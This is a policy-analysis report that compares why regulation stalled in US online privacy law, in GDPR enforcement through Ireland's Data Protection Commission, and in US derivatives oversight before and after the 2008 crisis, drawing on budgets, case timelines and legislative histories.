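In 2001 President George W. Bush appointed a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, who changed the agency's position. Muris (2001), in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, called for "more law enforcement, not more laws". He argued that a law covering only the internet would be arbitrary because companies collected more data offline than online. He added that customers could barely understand the privacy notices a recent law had required banks to send. These were reasonable objections to the FTC's proposal.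 But Muris overstated the industry's voluntary progress by saying that only 2% of sites had any privacy notice in 1998, when the survey's figure was 14%.

The change in 2001 was a choice between two ways of dealing with a recognised problem. Muris accepted that the problem was real and that government should act on it. He promised to raise spending on privacy by 50%, and LinuxSecurity's *New FTC head wants pause in push for privacy laws* (2001) reports that he planned to increase the privacy staff from 36 to 60. He also proposed a national "do not call" list for people who did not want calls from telemarketers, and the list opened in 2003.

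### Why the children's law passed

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act less than five months after the FTC asked for it. The act applies to commercial sites aimed at children and to other sites whose operators know a user is a child. Operators must get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from anyone under 13. The FTC finished its detailed rule in October 1999, and by the end of April 2001 it had settled its first three cases, two of them for $35,000 each.

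Of the 212 children's sites the FTC surveyed in 1998, 89% collected personal information from children, and fewer than 10% gave parents any control over it. The figures for adults were also poor, so the evidence cannot explain why only the children's privacy law passed.

The better explanation is that the children's privacy law cost few people much. The FTC had proposed some protection for teenagers too, but Congress left them out. Advertisers earned little from younger children online, and a general website could largely avoid the law by telling them not to use it. Congress put the measure into a huge spending bill, so it never needed a separate vote. It also didn't have to replace strong state laws, because there were almost none.

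Sympathy for children must have helped, but it has not always been enough to pass a law. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91–3 for a bill that would have extended similar protection to teenagers, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended. By then teenagers were a large part of social media's audience, and companies had more to lose from such a law.

Sites can also comply with the children's law without making it effective. Many ask only for a date of birth, and children can lie. In a 2011 survey, danah boyd and colleagues found that many parents had knowingly helped children under 13 join Facebook. The FTC still enforces the law against large companies. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* describes a $10 million settlement with Disney over data collected from children who watched its videos on YouTube.

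### Twenty-six years of general privacy bills

Members of Congress have introduced many general privacy bills since 2000. These are some of the best known.

| Year | Proposal | How far it got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | Online Personal Privacy Act | A Senate committee approved it 15–8; the Senate never voted |
| 2011 | Commercial Privacy Bill of Rights Act | No committee vote |
| 2015 | White House draft of a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights | No vote |
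| 2022 | American Data Privacy and Protection Act | A House committee approved it 53–2; the House never voted |
| 2024 | American Privacy Rights Act | A House committee cancelled its vote |
| 2026 | SECURE Data Act | A House subcommittee held a hearing in June |

The recent bills faced the same disagreement over preemption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws. Companies want a federal privacy law to do this so that they can follow one set of rules, but states with strong privacy laws want to keep them. The parties also disagree about whether individuals should be able to sue companies that break the law.

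The 2022 bill came closest to passing. Its sponsors included senior members of both parties, and it would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed. But it would also have overridden much of California's law. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House and a Californian, said it did not guarantee the protections her state already had, and she did not bring it to a vote. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

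In 2024 Cantwell agreed on a new bill with the Republican chair of the House committee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers. House Republican leaders objected to it, and the committee called off its vote at the last minute.

House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026, and it has so far split the parties. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes the bill as an intended alternative to Europe's rules. At a June hearing, its supporters said that 22 states had passed privacy laws, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Republicans argued that businesses needed one standard, while Democrats objected to replacing stronger state laws.

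The US still has no general federal privacy law in late 2026. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP said the chance of one passing by the end of the year was "vanishingly small" (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*). He saw no bipartisan bill with real momentum. The lawyer David Saunders told Quinlan that some earlier bills failed because lawmakers from California and other states opposed preemption. He also thought Congress gave higher priority to the economy, immigration and national security.

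Meanwhile, states keep passing privacy laws. In *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, a technology trade association's announcement, Jones (2026) counts four states that enacted new laws this year. Quinlan names Oklahoma, Louisiana, Alabama and Vermont. Each new law gives companies another reason to want a single federal standard, but it also means more people could lose something under one.

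### What the FTC could enforce

The FTC has had few people working on privacy throughout this period. In 2019 its chairman, Joseph Simons, told Congress that 40 full-time employees oversaw internet privacy and data security. The Hill's *FTC says it only has 40 employees overseeing privacy and data security* reports that he compared this staff with about 110 employees at the Irish data protection regulator and about 500 at the British one. The 40 FTC employees had brought about 20 cases a year. Simons said another $50 million would pay for 160 more staff.

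The FTC's latest budget request includes 71 full-time posts and about $17.8 million for its privacy and identity protection division. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29.12 million. The figures are not directly comparable, because the FTC division also works on identity theft and other parts of the agency sometimes handle privacy cases. The 71 posts may be an overestimate, since the request is based on the FTC's 2025 funding and Congress gave the whole agency about 10% less for 2026.

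Even so, the FTC seems to be limited more by its legal authority than by a shortage of staff. In 2019, with its 40 privacy employees, it obtained a $5 billion penalty from Facebook, then by far the largest for a privacy violation anywhere. It could seek the penalty because Facebook had broken an earlier settlement with the agency. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and no federal law requires most companies to limit the data they collect about adults. With more lawyers, the FTC would bring more cases, but it still could not enforce duties that Congress has not created.

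### California's protected budget

California got its privacy law largely because a wealthy property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, paid to put one on the 2018 ballot. Legislators passed their own version in about a week so that he would withdraw his. Two years later voters approved a stronger law, Proposition 24, which created the California Privacy Protection Agency. The law gives the agency $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living, which is about five times as much per resident as the FTC's privacy division receives. The legislature may amend the law only in ways that further its purpose.

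The guarantee protects the agency from the kind of underfunding that Freeman and Jacobs describe at federal agencies, since opponents who lost the 2020 vote cannot easily cut its budget. But the money did not make the new agency ready to work immediately. Proposition 24 required final rules by July 2022, and the agency finished the first set in March 2023. It has since become more active, and in September 2025 it fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, its largest penalty at the time.

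Guaranteed funding also did not protect the agency from political pressure. The agency had the staff to write broad rules on automated decisions, but in 2025 its board narrowed the planned rules after business groups, legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom complained about them.

The agency, which has its own income and a legal duty to protect privacy, has also affected the federal debate. In July 2022 its board voted to oppose the federal privacy bill because it would have weakened California's law.

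### The American verdict

Congress's failure to pass a general privacy law has been the binding constraint in the US since 2000. A lack of recognition delayed regulation for adults only until then, while the FTC waited for self-regulation to work. This part of the finding is strong, because a lack of recognition cannot explain the delay after the FTC had asked Congress for a general law and senators had drafted several.

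From 2001 to about 2018, the most likely obstacle was weak political will. The administration preferred enforcement, Congress was busy with terrorism and later the financial crisis, and no sponsor seems to have put much effort into a general privacy bill. Companies lobbied against several bills, but there is no clear record that any particular industry action stopped one, so this finding is tentative.

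Since 2022 the constraint has been organised opposition, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. A federal privacy bill passed committee 53–2 but never reached the floor, so lack of interest was not what stopped it. Unusually, some of the most effective opponents wanted more privacy protection. If business groups dropped their demand for preemption of state law, California would have little reason to object, but companies would then gain less from a federal law and might oppose it.

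Implementation capacity would probably be the next problem if a bill passed. MLex reported in May 2026 that the FTC's limited resources could raise concerns about the House bill.

### How a European case travels

The GDPR faced heavy lobbying too, and members of the European Parliament proposed more than 3,000 amendments. It passed partly because European preemption worked differently. Member states already had privacy laws based on the 1995 directive, and the new regulation replaced them with a standard that was mostly as strict or stricter, so people who cared about privacy lost little. Companies also benefited, because they got a single rulebook and, for most cross-border matters, a single regulator. Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance in June 2013 strengthened political will, and in March 2014 Parliament backed the proposal by 621 votes to 10.

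That single regulator is called the lead authority. When a company's use of data affects people in several countries, a complaint goes through these steps:

1. A person complains to the data protection authority in their own country.
2. The authorities identify the lead, which is the authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. This is usually its European headquarters.
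3. The lead authority investigates. The others can send information and comments, but the lead controls the file.
4. The lead sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object.
5. If the lead accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two more weeks.
6. If the lead rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together all the national authorities. The Board normally needs a two-thirds majority to decide within a month, or two months for a complex case. If it fails, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority.
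7. The lead has one month to issue a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

The GDPR sets short deadlines from the fourth step onwards but none for the investigation. A slow lead authority could therefore hold up a case for years before the other authorities had a draft to object to. In an emergency, another authority can impose measures in its own country, but only for up to three months. Norway did this against Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2023.

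Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok, LinkedIn and X all have their European headquarters in Ireland. They chose it for its low corporate tax, its English-speaking workforce and the companies already there. Under the GDPR, this made a regulator in a country of about five million people responsible for most of the largest cases in Europe.

### Complaints, decisions and fines

The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows a growing workload.

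| Irish Data Protection Commission | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New cases, including requests for advice | 11,091 | 16,160 |
| Cases concluded | 10,510 | 11,734 |
| Formal complaints concluded | 2,357 | 2,569 |
| Cross-border complaints concluded | 145 | 208 |
| Fines | €652 million | €531 million |

*Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 Annual Report* (Dissent, 2025) reports that the 2024 fines came from 11 inquiries. Nearly all of the 2025 total was one €530 million fine against TikTok for sending European users' data to China, so annual totals are a poor measure of how much the regulator does. The backlog is probably a better measure. New cases rose by 45% in 2025, while concluded cases rose by only 12%. The Commission says people used AI to write many of the new complaints.

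National authorities across Europe issued €1.15 billion in fines in 2025, according to MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*, and Ireland accounted for almost half. Ireland has issued €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, but the state has received far less because a court must confirm each fine before the company pays it, and companies have appealed against most of the largest. According to a survey of fines by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), companies have won appeals in most of the countries it covers.

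Critics say enforcement is too rare. The campaign group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calculated in *Data Protection Day* that only 1.3% of cases before European authorities from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine. PPC Land's *GDPR enforcement data shows low fine rates across European authorities* gives national rates as high as 6.84% in Slovakia and 4.19% in Bulgaria.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. In Ireland, 42% of complaints are about organisations that did not properly answer a person's request for their own data. Many of these complaints began as disputes with an employer or as bad customer service, and a fine would rarely be appropriate.

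The figures for cross-border cases are more worrying. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, counted 159 enforcement measures in these cases by late 2022, and 64% of them were only reprimands (*2023 DPA report*, 2023).

### Money, procedure or reluctance?

People who think European authorities have enforced the GDPR poorly offer three explanations. The authorities may have too little money, the cross-border procedure may be badly designed, or some authorities, especially Ireland's, may not want to punish the companies they supervise.

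The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA 2024) interviewed staff at data protection authorities in all 27 member states. Many said they were short of people, money and technical experts, and that handling complaints left too little time for their own investigations. Such statements are weak evidence on their own, but the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that ten national authorities still had budgets under €2 million, which would make it hard to investigate any large technology company.

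Ireland's record supports this explanation less well. Its regulator, the Data Protection Commission, more than doubled its staff between 2019 and 2025. For 2026 it asked the government for about €10 million more and got €3 million, but *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that it had not spent its full budget in some earlier years. The Commission said those underspends were in the past, and that a government pause on recruitment had recently stopped it from hiring more staff.

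Three complaints that campaigners filed in the same week in May 2018 help to separate money from procedure.

| Company | Authority that decided | Date of decision | Time taken | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | France | January 2019 | 8 months | €50 million |
| Amazon | Luxembourg, as lead authority | July 2021 | 38 months | €746 million |
| Facebook and Instagram | Ireland, as lead authority | December 2022 | 55 months | €390 million |

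France could decide the Google case alone because Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions about data, so there was no lead authority. The other two cases went through the full procedure and took years longer. The three cases differ in other ways, so they cannot give a precise estimate, but they suggest that the procedure caused much of the delay. In the Irish case, the Commission took more than 40 of the 55 months to produce its first draft decision, a stage for which the GDPR sets no deadline.

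French cookie cases support the same conclusion. A separate EU directive governs cookies, the small files that websites store on users' devices, and it has no lead-authority system. In December 2020 the French regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million under that directive without waiting for Ireland or Luxembourg, where the GDPR sends cases against the two companies.

Procedure cannot explain the Irish regulator's drafts, though. It proposed fining WhatsApp €30–50 million, but after the Board intervened the final fine was €225 million. It proposed fining Facebook €28–36 million, and the final fine was €210 million. It also accepted Facebook's argument that its contract with users allowed personalised advertising, but the Board rejected that argument. The regulator did not want to fine Meta at all for unlawfully sending European data to the US. The Board insisted, and in May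 2023 Meta was fined €1.2 billion, still the largest GDPR fine.

ICCL calculated that the Board had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in EU-level cases and only one decision by any other country. The percentage is based on few cases, since the EDPB (2023) counted just 11 binding decisions by late 2023, and it counts partial changes as overrulings. But every large correction to a fine went in the same direction. Ireland's Data Protection Commission then challenged the Board's orders to investigate Meta further in court, and lost in January 2025. It argued that the Board had exceeded its powers. That is a legitimate legal question, but an authority eager to investigate Meta would have had little reason to raise it.

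The Irish regulator says it is unfair to call it soft on large technology companies. It points to more than €4 billion in fines, although the Board's interventions produced a large share of that total.

The Commission has shown less reluctance since 2023. New commissioners took over in 2024, and other authorities accepted the €530 million TikTok decision without a dispute. Some critics remain suspicious because the third commissioner, Niamh Sweeney, appointed in October 2025, used to work on public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp. Her appointment is weak evidence of how the Commission will decide cases.

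### The European verdict

Europe's main problem with the GDPR has been implementation. From 2018 to 2023, the cross-border procedure was the main limit on enforcement in the largest cases, and the Irish Data Protection Commission's reluctance to act made it worse. The procedure gave the Irish regulator control of these cases without deadlines, so its reluctance did more harm than it otherwise could have. A more eager regulator would have finished sooner under the same rules. The evidence is fairly strong on procedure but somewhat weaker on reluctance, since the Irish regulator may have sincerely held a narrower view of the law. This report codes the faulty procedure as a lack of implementation capacity because the other authorities had no legal power to make the lead authority act.

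Money probably matters more for ordinary complaints and for the smallest authorities, but the evidence for this is mostly the authorities' own accounts.

The EU changed the procedure with a regulation adopted in November 2025. Authorities will have 12 months to complete a simple cross-border investigation and 15 months for others, with an extension of up to 12 months for the most complex. The regulation also sets common rules on when a complaint is admissible and when each side may comment. It applies from April 2027. If Ireland had kept to such a timetable in the Facebook case, it would have finished its investigation by about August 2020 instead of producing a first draft in October 2021.

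Noyb says the deadlines are still too long and that the new steps could make procedures more complicated. The Irish regulator expects the common rules on complaints, together with EU laws on AI and political advertising, to greatly increase its workload. The number of cross-border cases is not falling either, and the EDPB's register recorded 414 new ones in 2025. Once procedures are faster, a lack of money may therefore be the next constraint.

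The law itself may also become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a plan to simplify digital regulation. According to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*, the European Data Protection Board and the EU's data protection supervisor supported simplification but warned that the proposal would narrow the law's protections.

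## Financial derivatives before and after the 2008 crisis

In May 1998 the head of a small US agency asked whether privately negotiated derivatives needed new rules. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) objected, and in 2000 Congress barred the agency from regulating most of this market. In 2008 such contracts helped bring down one of the world's largest insurers. Congress then made the same agency the market's main regulator.

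| Stage | Before the crisis | After the crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First credible warning | May 1994 | September 2008 |
| Officials accept that government should act | Spring 1998, at one agency | May 2009 |
| First formal proposal | 1994, a House bill | August 2009 |
| Law passes | None; a law of December 2000 rules out most regulation | July 2010 |
| Firms have to clear common swaps | – | From March 2013 |

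### One contract, with and without a clearinghouse

Two parties negotiate an over-the-counter (OTC) derivative privately instead of trading it on an exchange. In a credit default swap, for example, a pension fund that owns a $100,000 bond issued by an airline might agree to pay an insurer $2,000 a year for five years. If the airline defaults in that time, the insurer pays the fund the difference between the bond's face value and its value after the default. If the bond is then worth $40,000, the insurer owes $60,000.

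The buyer doesn't have to own the bond. In *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis*, Stout (2011) compares buying a swap without owning the bond to buying a betting ticket on a horse. If nine hedge funds with no airline bonds bought the same protection, the insurer would owe $600,000 in total over a single $100,000 bond, and nothing in a private contract guarantees that it has the money.

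Central clearing reduces that danger. Once the fund and the insurer have agreed terms, a clearinghouse steps between them, so that each has a contract with the clearinghouse instead of with the other. The insurer puts down a deposit, called initial margin. Suppose that after a year the airline is in trouble and new protection costs $7,000 a year. The insurer still receives only $2,000 a year, so with four years left, its side of the contract has lost roughly $20,000 in value. It has to pay that amount day by day as the price moves. If it misses a payment, the clearinghouse closes the contract and uses the insurer's deposit to cover any further loss, then draws on a pool that all its members have paid into.

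A seller that can't pay therefore fails early, while its losses are still small. But clearing works only for contracts standard enough to price every day, and it concentrates risk in the clearinghouse, which itself must not fail.

### The warning of 1994

Derivatives grew quickly in the early 1990s, and several committees of Congress asked the GAO to study them. In *Financial Derivatives*, the agency's head testified that 15 closely linked dealers did much of the OTC business in the US (Bowsher, 1994). The sudden failure of one could endanger the others, including federally insured banks, and might lead to a taxpayer-funded bailout. Bowsher also testified that a gap in the law left insurance companies' derivatives affiliates without federal oversight, although insurers' derivatives business had doubled between 1990 and 1992.

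GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994) mainly recommended that Congress require federal regulation of all major OTC dealers. A House bill that GAO discussed in June 1994 would have made regulators set consistent standards for capital, disclosure and examinations, but it did not pass. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that new legislation was unnecessary.

In March 1995 six large securities firms published a voluntary framework for estimating their own risks and sharing the results with regulators. The framework did not address insurers. The GAO eventually closed its recommendation as not implemented, commenting that the firms' voluntary action "has replaced the urgency for congressional action". GAO's follow-up report, *Financial Derivatives* (1996), found that many of the agency's concerns remained valid.

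The GAO can only advise, so its report does not count as recognition by officials with power to act. The sponsors of the House bill recognised the problem, but most regulators thought the dealers could manage it themselves.

### Brooksley Born's questions

Brooksley Born became chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) in 1996. The CFTC regulated futures, which are standard derivatives traded on exchanges. In 1993 it had exempted most swaps from nearly all its rules except those against fraud and manipulation. Since then the market had more than doubled, and many companies and public bodies had lost money in it.

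In May 1998 the CFTC published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a concept release, or list of questions for public comment. It put outstanding interest-rate and currency contracts at $28.7 trillion in notional value, the amount on which the parties calculate their payments ($100,000 in the airline example). Their market value was about $860 billion. The commissioners asked whether dealers should have to register, hold capital, report trades or use clearinghouses. They wrote that they had "no preconceived result in mind" and that any new restrictions would apply only to future contracts.

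Born had raised the subject with other regulators in April. Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes handwritten notes of that meeting, which the Clinton Presidential Library later released. According to the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said the financial community was "petrified" and warned that the Treasury would publicly deny the CFTC's jurisdiction if Born went ahead. Greenspan worried that trading would move to London. SEC chairman Arthur Levitt thought it would be "problematic" for the CFTC to act without the other agencies' support. It is unclear who took the notes or how closely they follow what was said, but the officials' later actions match them. On the day the CFTC issued its release, Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt published a joint statement expressing "grave concerns".

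The three officials' best argument was about legal certainty. US law generally banned futures trading outside an exchange, so a court that decided a swap was really a future could refuse to enforce it. A firm losing money on a swap would have good reason to ask for such a ruling. The 1993 exemption had reduced this danger, and they feared that the CFTC's questions would revive it. The CFTC had tried to prevent that by stating that all existing exemptions remained in force. Sarah Rosen, a White House economic adviser, thought the Treasury's case was weak and wrote in an email, "By this argument, we could never discuss possible regulation of any market."

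The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC drafted a bill that would stop the CFTC from making rules on over-the-counter derivatives for more than two years. In July 1998, Born told a House committee that a similar bill would prevent her agency, the CFTC, from acting even in an emergency (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998). The industry also opposed her. The Securities Industry Association, the trade body for securities firms, set out its disagreement in a comment letter that October (*Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release*, 1998).

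In the meantime the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had almost collapsed. It had started 1998 with less than $5 billion of its own capital, and it held derivatives with a notional value of about $1.4 trillion. When Russia defaulted on its debt that August, the fund's bets went wrong. The Federal Reserve feared that a sudden failure would hurt the whole market, and in September it persuaded 14 banks and securities firms to put $3.6 billion into the fund.

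This might have been the focusing event Born needed, but in October Congress passed a six-month ban on new CFTC rules for OTC derivatives as part of a spending bill. The rescue had cost taxpayers nothing, which may have made it easier to see the episode as proof that the market could correct itself.

Born left office in June 1999. That November, a working group of the heads of the four agencies, including her successor, unanimously recommended that Congress exclude most financial derivatives between large institutions from the CFTC's oversight. But the group supported a legal framework for clearinghouses. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which passed inside another spending bill in December 2000, followed most of this advice. It allowed firms to clear swaps but did not require them to. An earlier version had passed the House by 377 votes to 4.

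### Had the government recognised the problem?

One agency's view that a risk is serious should count as government recognition for as long as that agency can act alone. If any agency's concern were enough, governments would hardly ever fail to recognise a risk, because someone in a large state is responsible for almost any risk. Requiring every agency to agree would be too strict. The CFTC could act alone in the spring of 1998, because it had granted the 1993 exemption and had the power to narrow it. After the October ban it could no longer do so, and the views that counted were those of Congress and the agencies that Congress listened to.

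Those officials did not all think alike. Greenspan believed that dealers would protect themselves by watching each other, and he seems to have doubted this only in October 2008, when he told Congress he had found a flaw in his thinking. Rubin's position is less clear. According to the April notes, he said he did not disagree with the substance of what the CFTC was doing. He later told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had not opposed regulating derivatives, but that the industry's resistance was "insurmountable". He had an obvious reason to say this after the crisis, but the notes suggest he already held this view in 1998, although his remark then may have been only a polite way to begin an objection.

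Advice from an economist on the White House staff is another sign of private recognition. While the working group was drafting its report on Long-Term Capital Management, he advised it to stress how fast markets had changed. He was not sure how much this explained, but he wrote that it "absolves us of regulating badly in the past".

The CFTC had therefore recognised the problem, and some people at the Treasury and the White House probably had too, but the Federal Reserve had not.

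### AIG's $79 billion exposure

American International Group (AIG) was like the insurer in the airline example, but on a much larger scale. Through its AIG Financial Products unit, it had a $79 billion exposure to mortgage-related securities, mostly from credit default swaps it had sold to banks. AIG thought it would almost never have to pay, so it held no reserves against these swaps. But many of the contracts required it to hand over cash if the securities lost value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG.

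Credit rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and the company could not meet the demands for cash that followed. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it $85 billion. The government eventually committed about $182 billion in total, which it later recovered with a profit. In addition to AIG's problems with swaps, its life insurers had lost about $21 billion by lending out securities and investing the proceeds in mortgage bonds.

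Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to investigate the crisis. In January 2011, a majority of six Democratic appointees, including Born, concluded that the crisis had been avoidable and found widespread failures in regulation. Their report called the 2000 law a "key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". The four Republican appointees dissented. In *Dissenting Statement* (Hennessey, 2011), Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas rejected explanations that relied on a single cause, such as unregulated derivatives, and listed ten causes instead. Peter Wallison dissented separately.

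### Did the 2000 law cause the crisis?

Stout argues that it did. For centuries, she writes, courts had refused to enforce derivatives that were purely speculative. Speculators moved to exchanges, where clearinghouses limited the damage they could do, and federal law later kept them there. The 2000 law legalised private speculation without such limits for the first time in US history. The global OTC market then grew from $95.2 trillion in notional value at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008, and several large firms failed or nearly failed because of bad bets.

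The growth figures support her less than they seem to. An increase from $95.2 trillion to $672.6 trillion in seven and a half years is about 30% a year. Under the older rules, the contracts in the CFTC's concept release grew by about 45% a year between the end of 1994 and mid-1997. The two sets of figures cover different contracts, but they provide no evidence that the 2000 law made the market as a whole grow faster. The CFTC's exemption had already let most swaps trade freely.

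Credit default swaps fit Stout's argument better. The 2000 law had removed doubts about whether state gambling laws or federal regulators could interfere with them, and their notional value rose from $6.4 trillion at the end of 2004 to $58.2 trillion at the end of 2007.

Wallison, of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thought derivatives played a marginal role in the crisis. He blamed government housing policy, which in his view had filled the financial system with about 27 million risky mortgages. He wrote that AIG was the only firm known to have failed because of credit default swaps, and that it appeared to be an outlier. When Lehman collapsed, firms that had sold swaps on its debt paid only $5.2 billion net to settle them. The Cato Institute, another free-market group, also gives derivatives a minor role apart from AIG. It adds that ordinary mortgage-backed securities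 are not derivatives, because investors pay their full market value upfront.

Wallison is probably right that bad mortgages would have caused a serious crisis anyway, but AIG is too big an exception to set aside. The government rescued the company and arranged for banks to receive full payment on about $62 billion of its mortgage swaps, so nobody found out what an AIG bankruptcy would have done to those banks. Derivatives also multiplied the losses on the mortgages. The Wall Street Journal found that one $38 million mortgage bond ended up in more than 30 pools of debt, mostly through side bets, and cost investors about $280 million.

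*Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (Gensler, 2010) took a position between the two. Gensler had supported the 2000 law as a Treasury official and chaired the CFTC after the crisis. He said the crisis had many causes but that derivatives "played a central role". "Central" may be too strong. The 2000 law most likely made the crisis worse, mainly through AIG and side bets on mortgages, without being its main cause.

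### Could the CFTC have supervised the market in 1998?

The CFTC had fewer than 600 employees in 1998 and little experience examining swap dealers. It also lacked data, because dealers did not have to report their private trades to it. The commissioners hoped the public comments on their release would supply some of that data.

The task was still smaller than one might guess from the notional figures. A few dealers did most of the business, and bank regulators already had examiners inside many of them. Some of the rules Born's agency was considering would also have needed few staff. If dealers had been required to clear standard swaps, clearinghouses would have done the daily work of pricing contracts and collecting margin, and the CFTC already supervised clearing in the futures markets. The idea was practical, since a London clearinghouse began handling interest-rate swaps in 1999.

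*Regulate OTC Derivatives by Deregulating Them* (Stout, 2009) favours a method that needs no regulator. Courts would again refuse to enforce purely speculative contracts, and few firms would risk signing one. But judges would have to decide which contracts were speculative, which is difficult because the same bank often hedges and speculates at once.

AIG's swaps would have been much harder to control. AIG sold most of its swaps on mortgage securities in the mid-2000s, so a rule that applied only to new contracts would have covered most of them. But these swaps were tailored to particular pools of securities that had no reliable daily price, so they could not have been cleared. Regulators would have needed rules on margin, capital or reporting, and staff who could understand the reports.

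AIG had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, with authority to examine the derivatives unit. The office's former director told the inquiry that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how large AIG's liability on credit default swaps was. The CFTC specialized in derivatives and might have done better, but probably not without more staff.

### What held regulation back before 2008

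The evidence is strong that organised opposition, mostly from other agencies, was the main limit on derivatives regulation from 1998 to 2000. The CFTC had the power to act and had begun to use it, three agencies took documented steps to stop it, and Congress removed that power. A shortage of capacity can't explain this, because the opponents complained about jurisdiction, legal certainty and competition from London rather than the CFTC's size. But the opposition rested partly on a failure to recognise the problem, since Greenspan would have had less reason to resist if he had seen the danger.

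In the years on either side, failure to recognize the problem more likely limited regulation. Most senior regulators in 1995 were satisfied with the voluntary framework. In 2005 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York pressed dealers to clear a backlog of unsigned paperwork on credit derivatives. Officials were therefore watching the market, but they worried more about the paperwork than about whether sellers could pay. This finding is tentative because the industry's lobbying in those years may also have discouraged officials from looking harder.

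### Writing the Dodd-Frank rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 gave the CFTC authority over most of the swaps market and the SEC authority over the smaller part based on individual companies' shares and debt. It required standard swaps to go through clearinghouses, dealers to register and hold capital, and firms to report their trades. Congress gave the agencies about a year to write most of the rules.

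| Rule | Agency | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearing of common interest-rate and credit swaps | CFTC | Applied from March 2013 |
| Electronic trading platforms for swaps | CFTC | Opened in October 2013 |
| Position limits | CFTC | A court struck them down in September 2012; the CFTC adopted new ones in October 2020 |
| Capital for swap dealers | CFTC | Adopted in July 2020 |
| Registration of dealers and reporting of trades | SEC | Applied from late 2021 |

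The law firm Davis Polk, which tracked the whole Act, found in September 2013 that agencies had missed about 60% of the deadlines that had passed. This is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because the average rule in Bednar's data took about ten months to go from proposal to final version. That pace would have left the agencies two months to draft dozens of rules for a market that most of them had never regulated. By that standard, the CFTC worked fairly quickly up to 2013.

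However, the CFTC was short of money. The administration asked for $308 million for the agency for 2012, the House voted for $172 million, and Congress settled on $205 million. The CFTC complained that its budget had not kept pace with its new duties. Most members of the House majority had opposed the Dodd-Frank Act, so they may have wanted to slow its implementation, but they were also cutting many other agencies' budgets. The CFTC's delays up to 2013 therefore tentatively count as a lack of implementation capacity, possibly caused by organised opposition.

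The SEC had about five times as many employees as the CFTC and a much smaller part of the market to regulate, yet it finished eight years later. A general shortage of staff can't explain that. Weak political will or a crowded agenda fits better, because the SEC had many other Dodd-Frank rules to write and its leaders seem to have given swaps low priority. In March 2021 Archegos, an investment firm that had used swaps to build up huge positions in a few companies' shares, collapsed and cost its banks more than $10 billion. The SEC's reporting rules came into force that November. Had they applied earlier, they might have shown regulators what Archegos was doing, provided someone examined the data.

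Position limits cap the number of contracts one trader can hold in a commodity such as oil or wheat. The CFTC adopted them in October 2011, and two financial trade associations sued. A federal judge struck the limits down two weeks before they were due to take effect, because the Act was ambiguous about whether the agency first had to find them necessary, and the agency had assumed it did not. The agency published new proposals in 2013, 2016 and 2020. Organised opposition caused the first part of this delay, and Congress's unclear drafting contributed. The rest looks more like weak political will. The delay may not have done much harm, as economists disagree about whether speculators have much effect on commodity prices.

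The main reform moved most interest-rate derivatives and credit default swaps into clearinghouses. Before the crisis, clearinghouses handled a minority of interest-rate swaps and almost no credit default swaps. In recent years, surveys by the Bank for International Settlements have put the cleared share, by worldwide notional value, at roughly three-quarters of interest-rate derivatives and well over half of credit default swaps. Very few currency derivatives are cleared, partly because the US Treasury exempted the most common kinds in 2012.

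No major clearinghouse failed when markets fell in March 2020. But clearinghouses and dealers demanded about $300 billion in extra margin within weeks, which left some firms short of cash when markets were already under stress.

### Fewer staff and far fewer cases

According to the CFTC's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), US swaps had a notional value of about $352 trillion in 2025 and US futures about $31 trillion. The agency has only about a quarter more staff than it had in 2007, when it mainly regulated futures.

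| Date | CFTC staff | Annual budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | 437 | $97 million |
| 2017 | About 703 | $250 million |
| September 2024 | About 708 | $365 million |
| September 2025 | About 556 | $365 million |
| March 2026 | 551 | $365 million |
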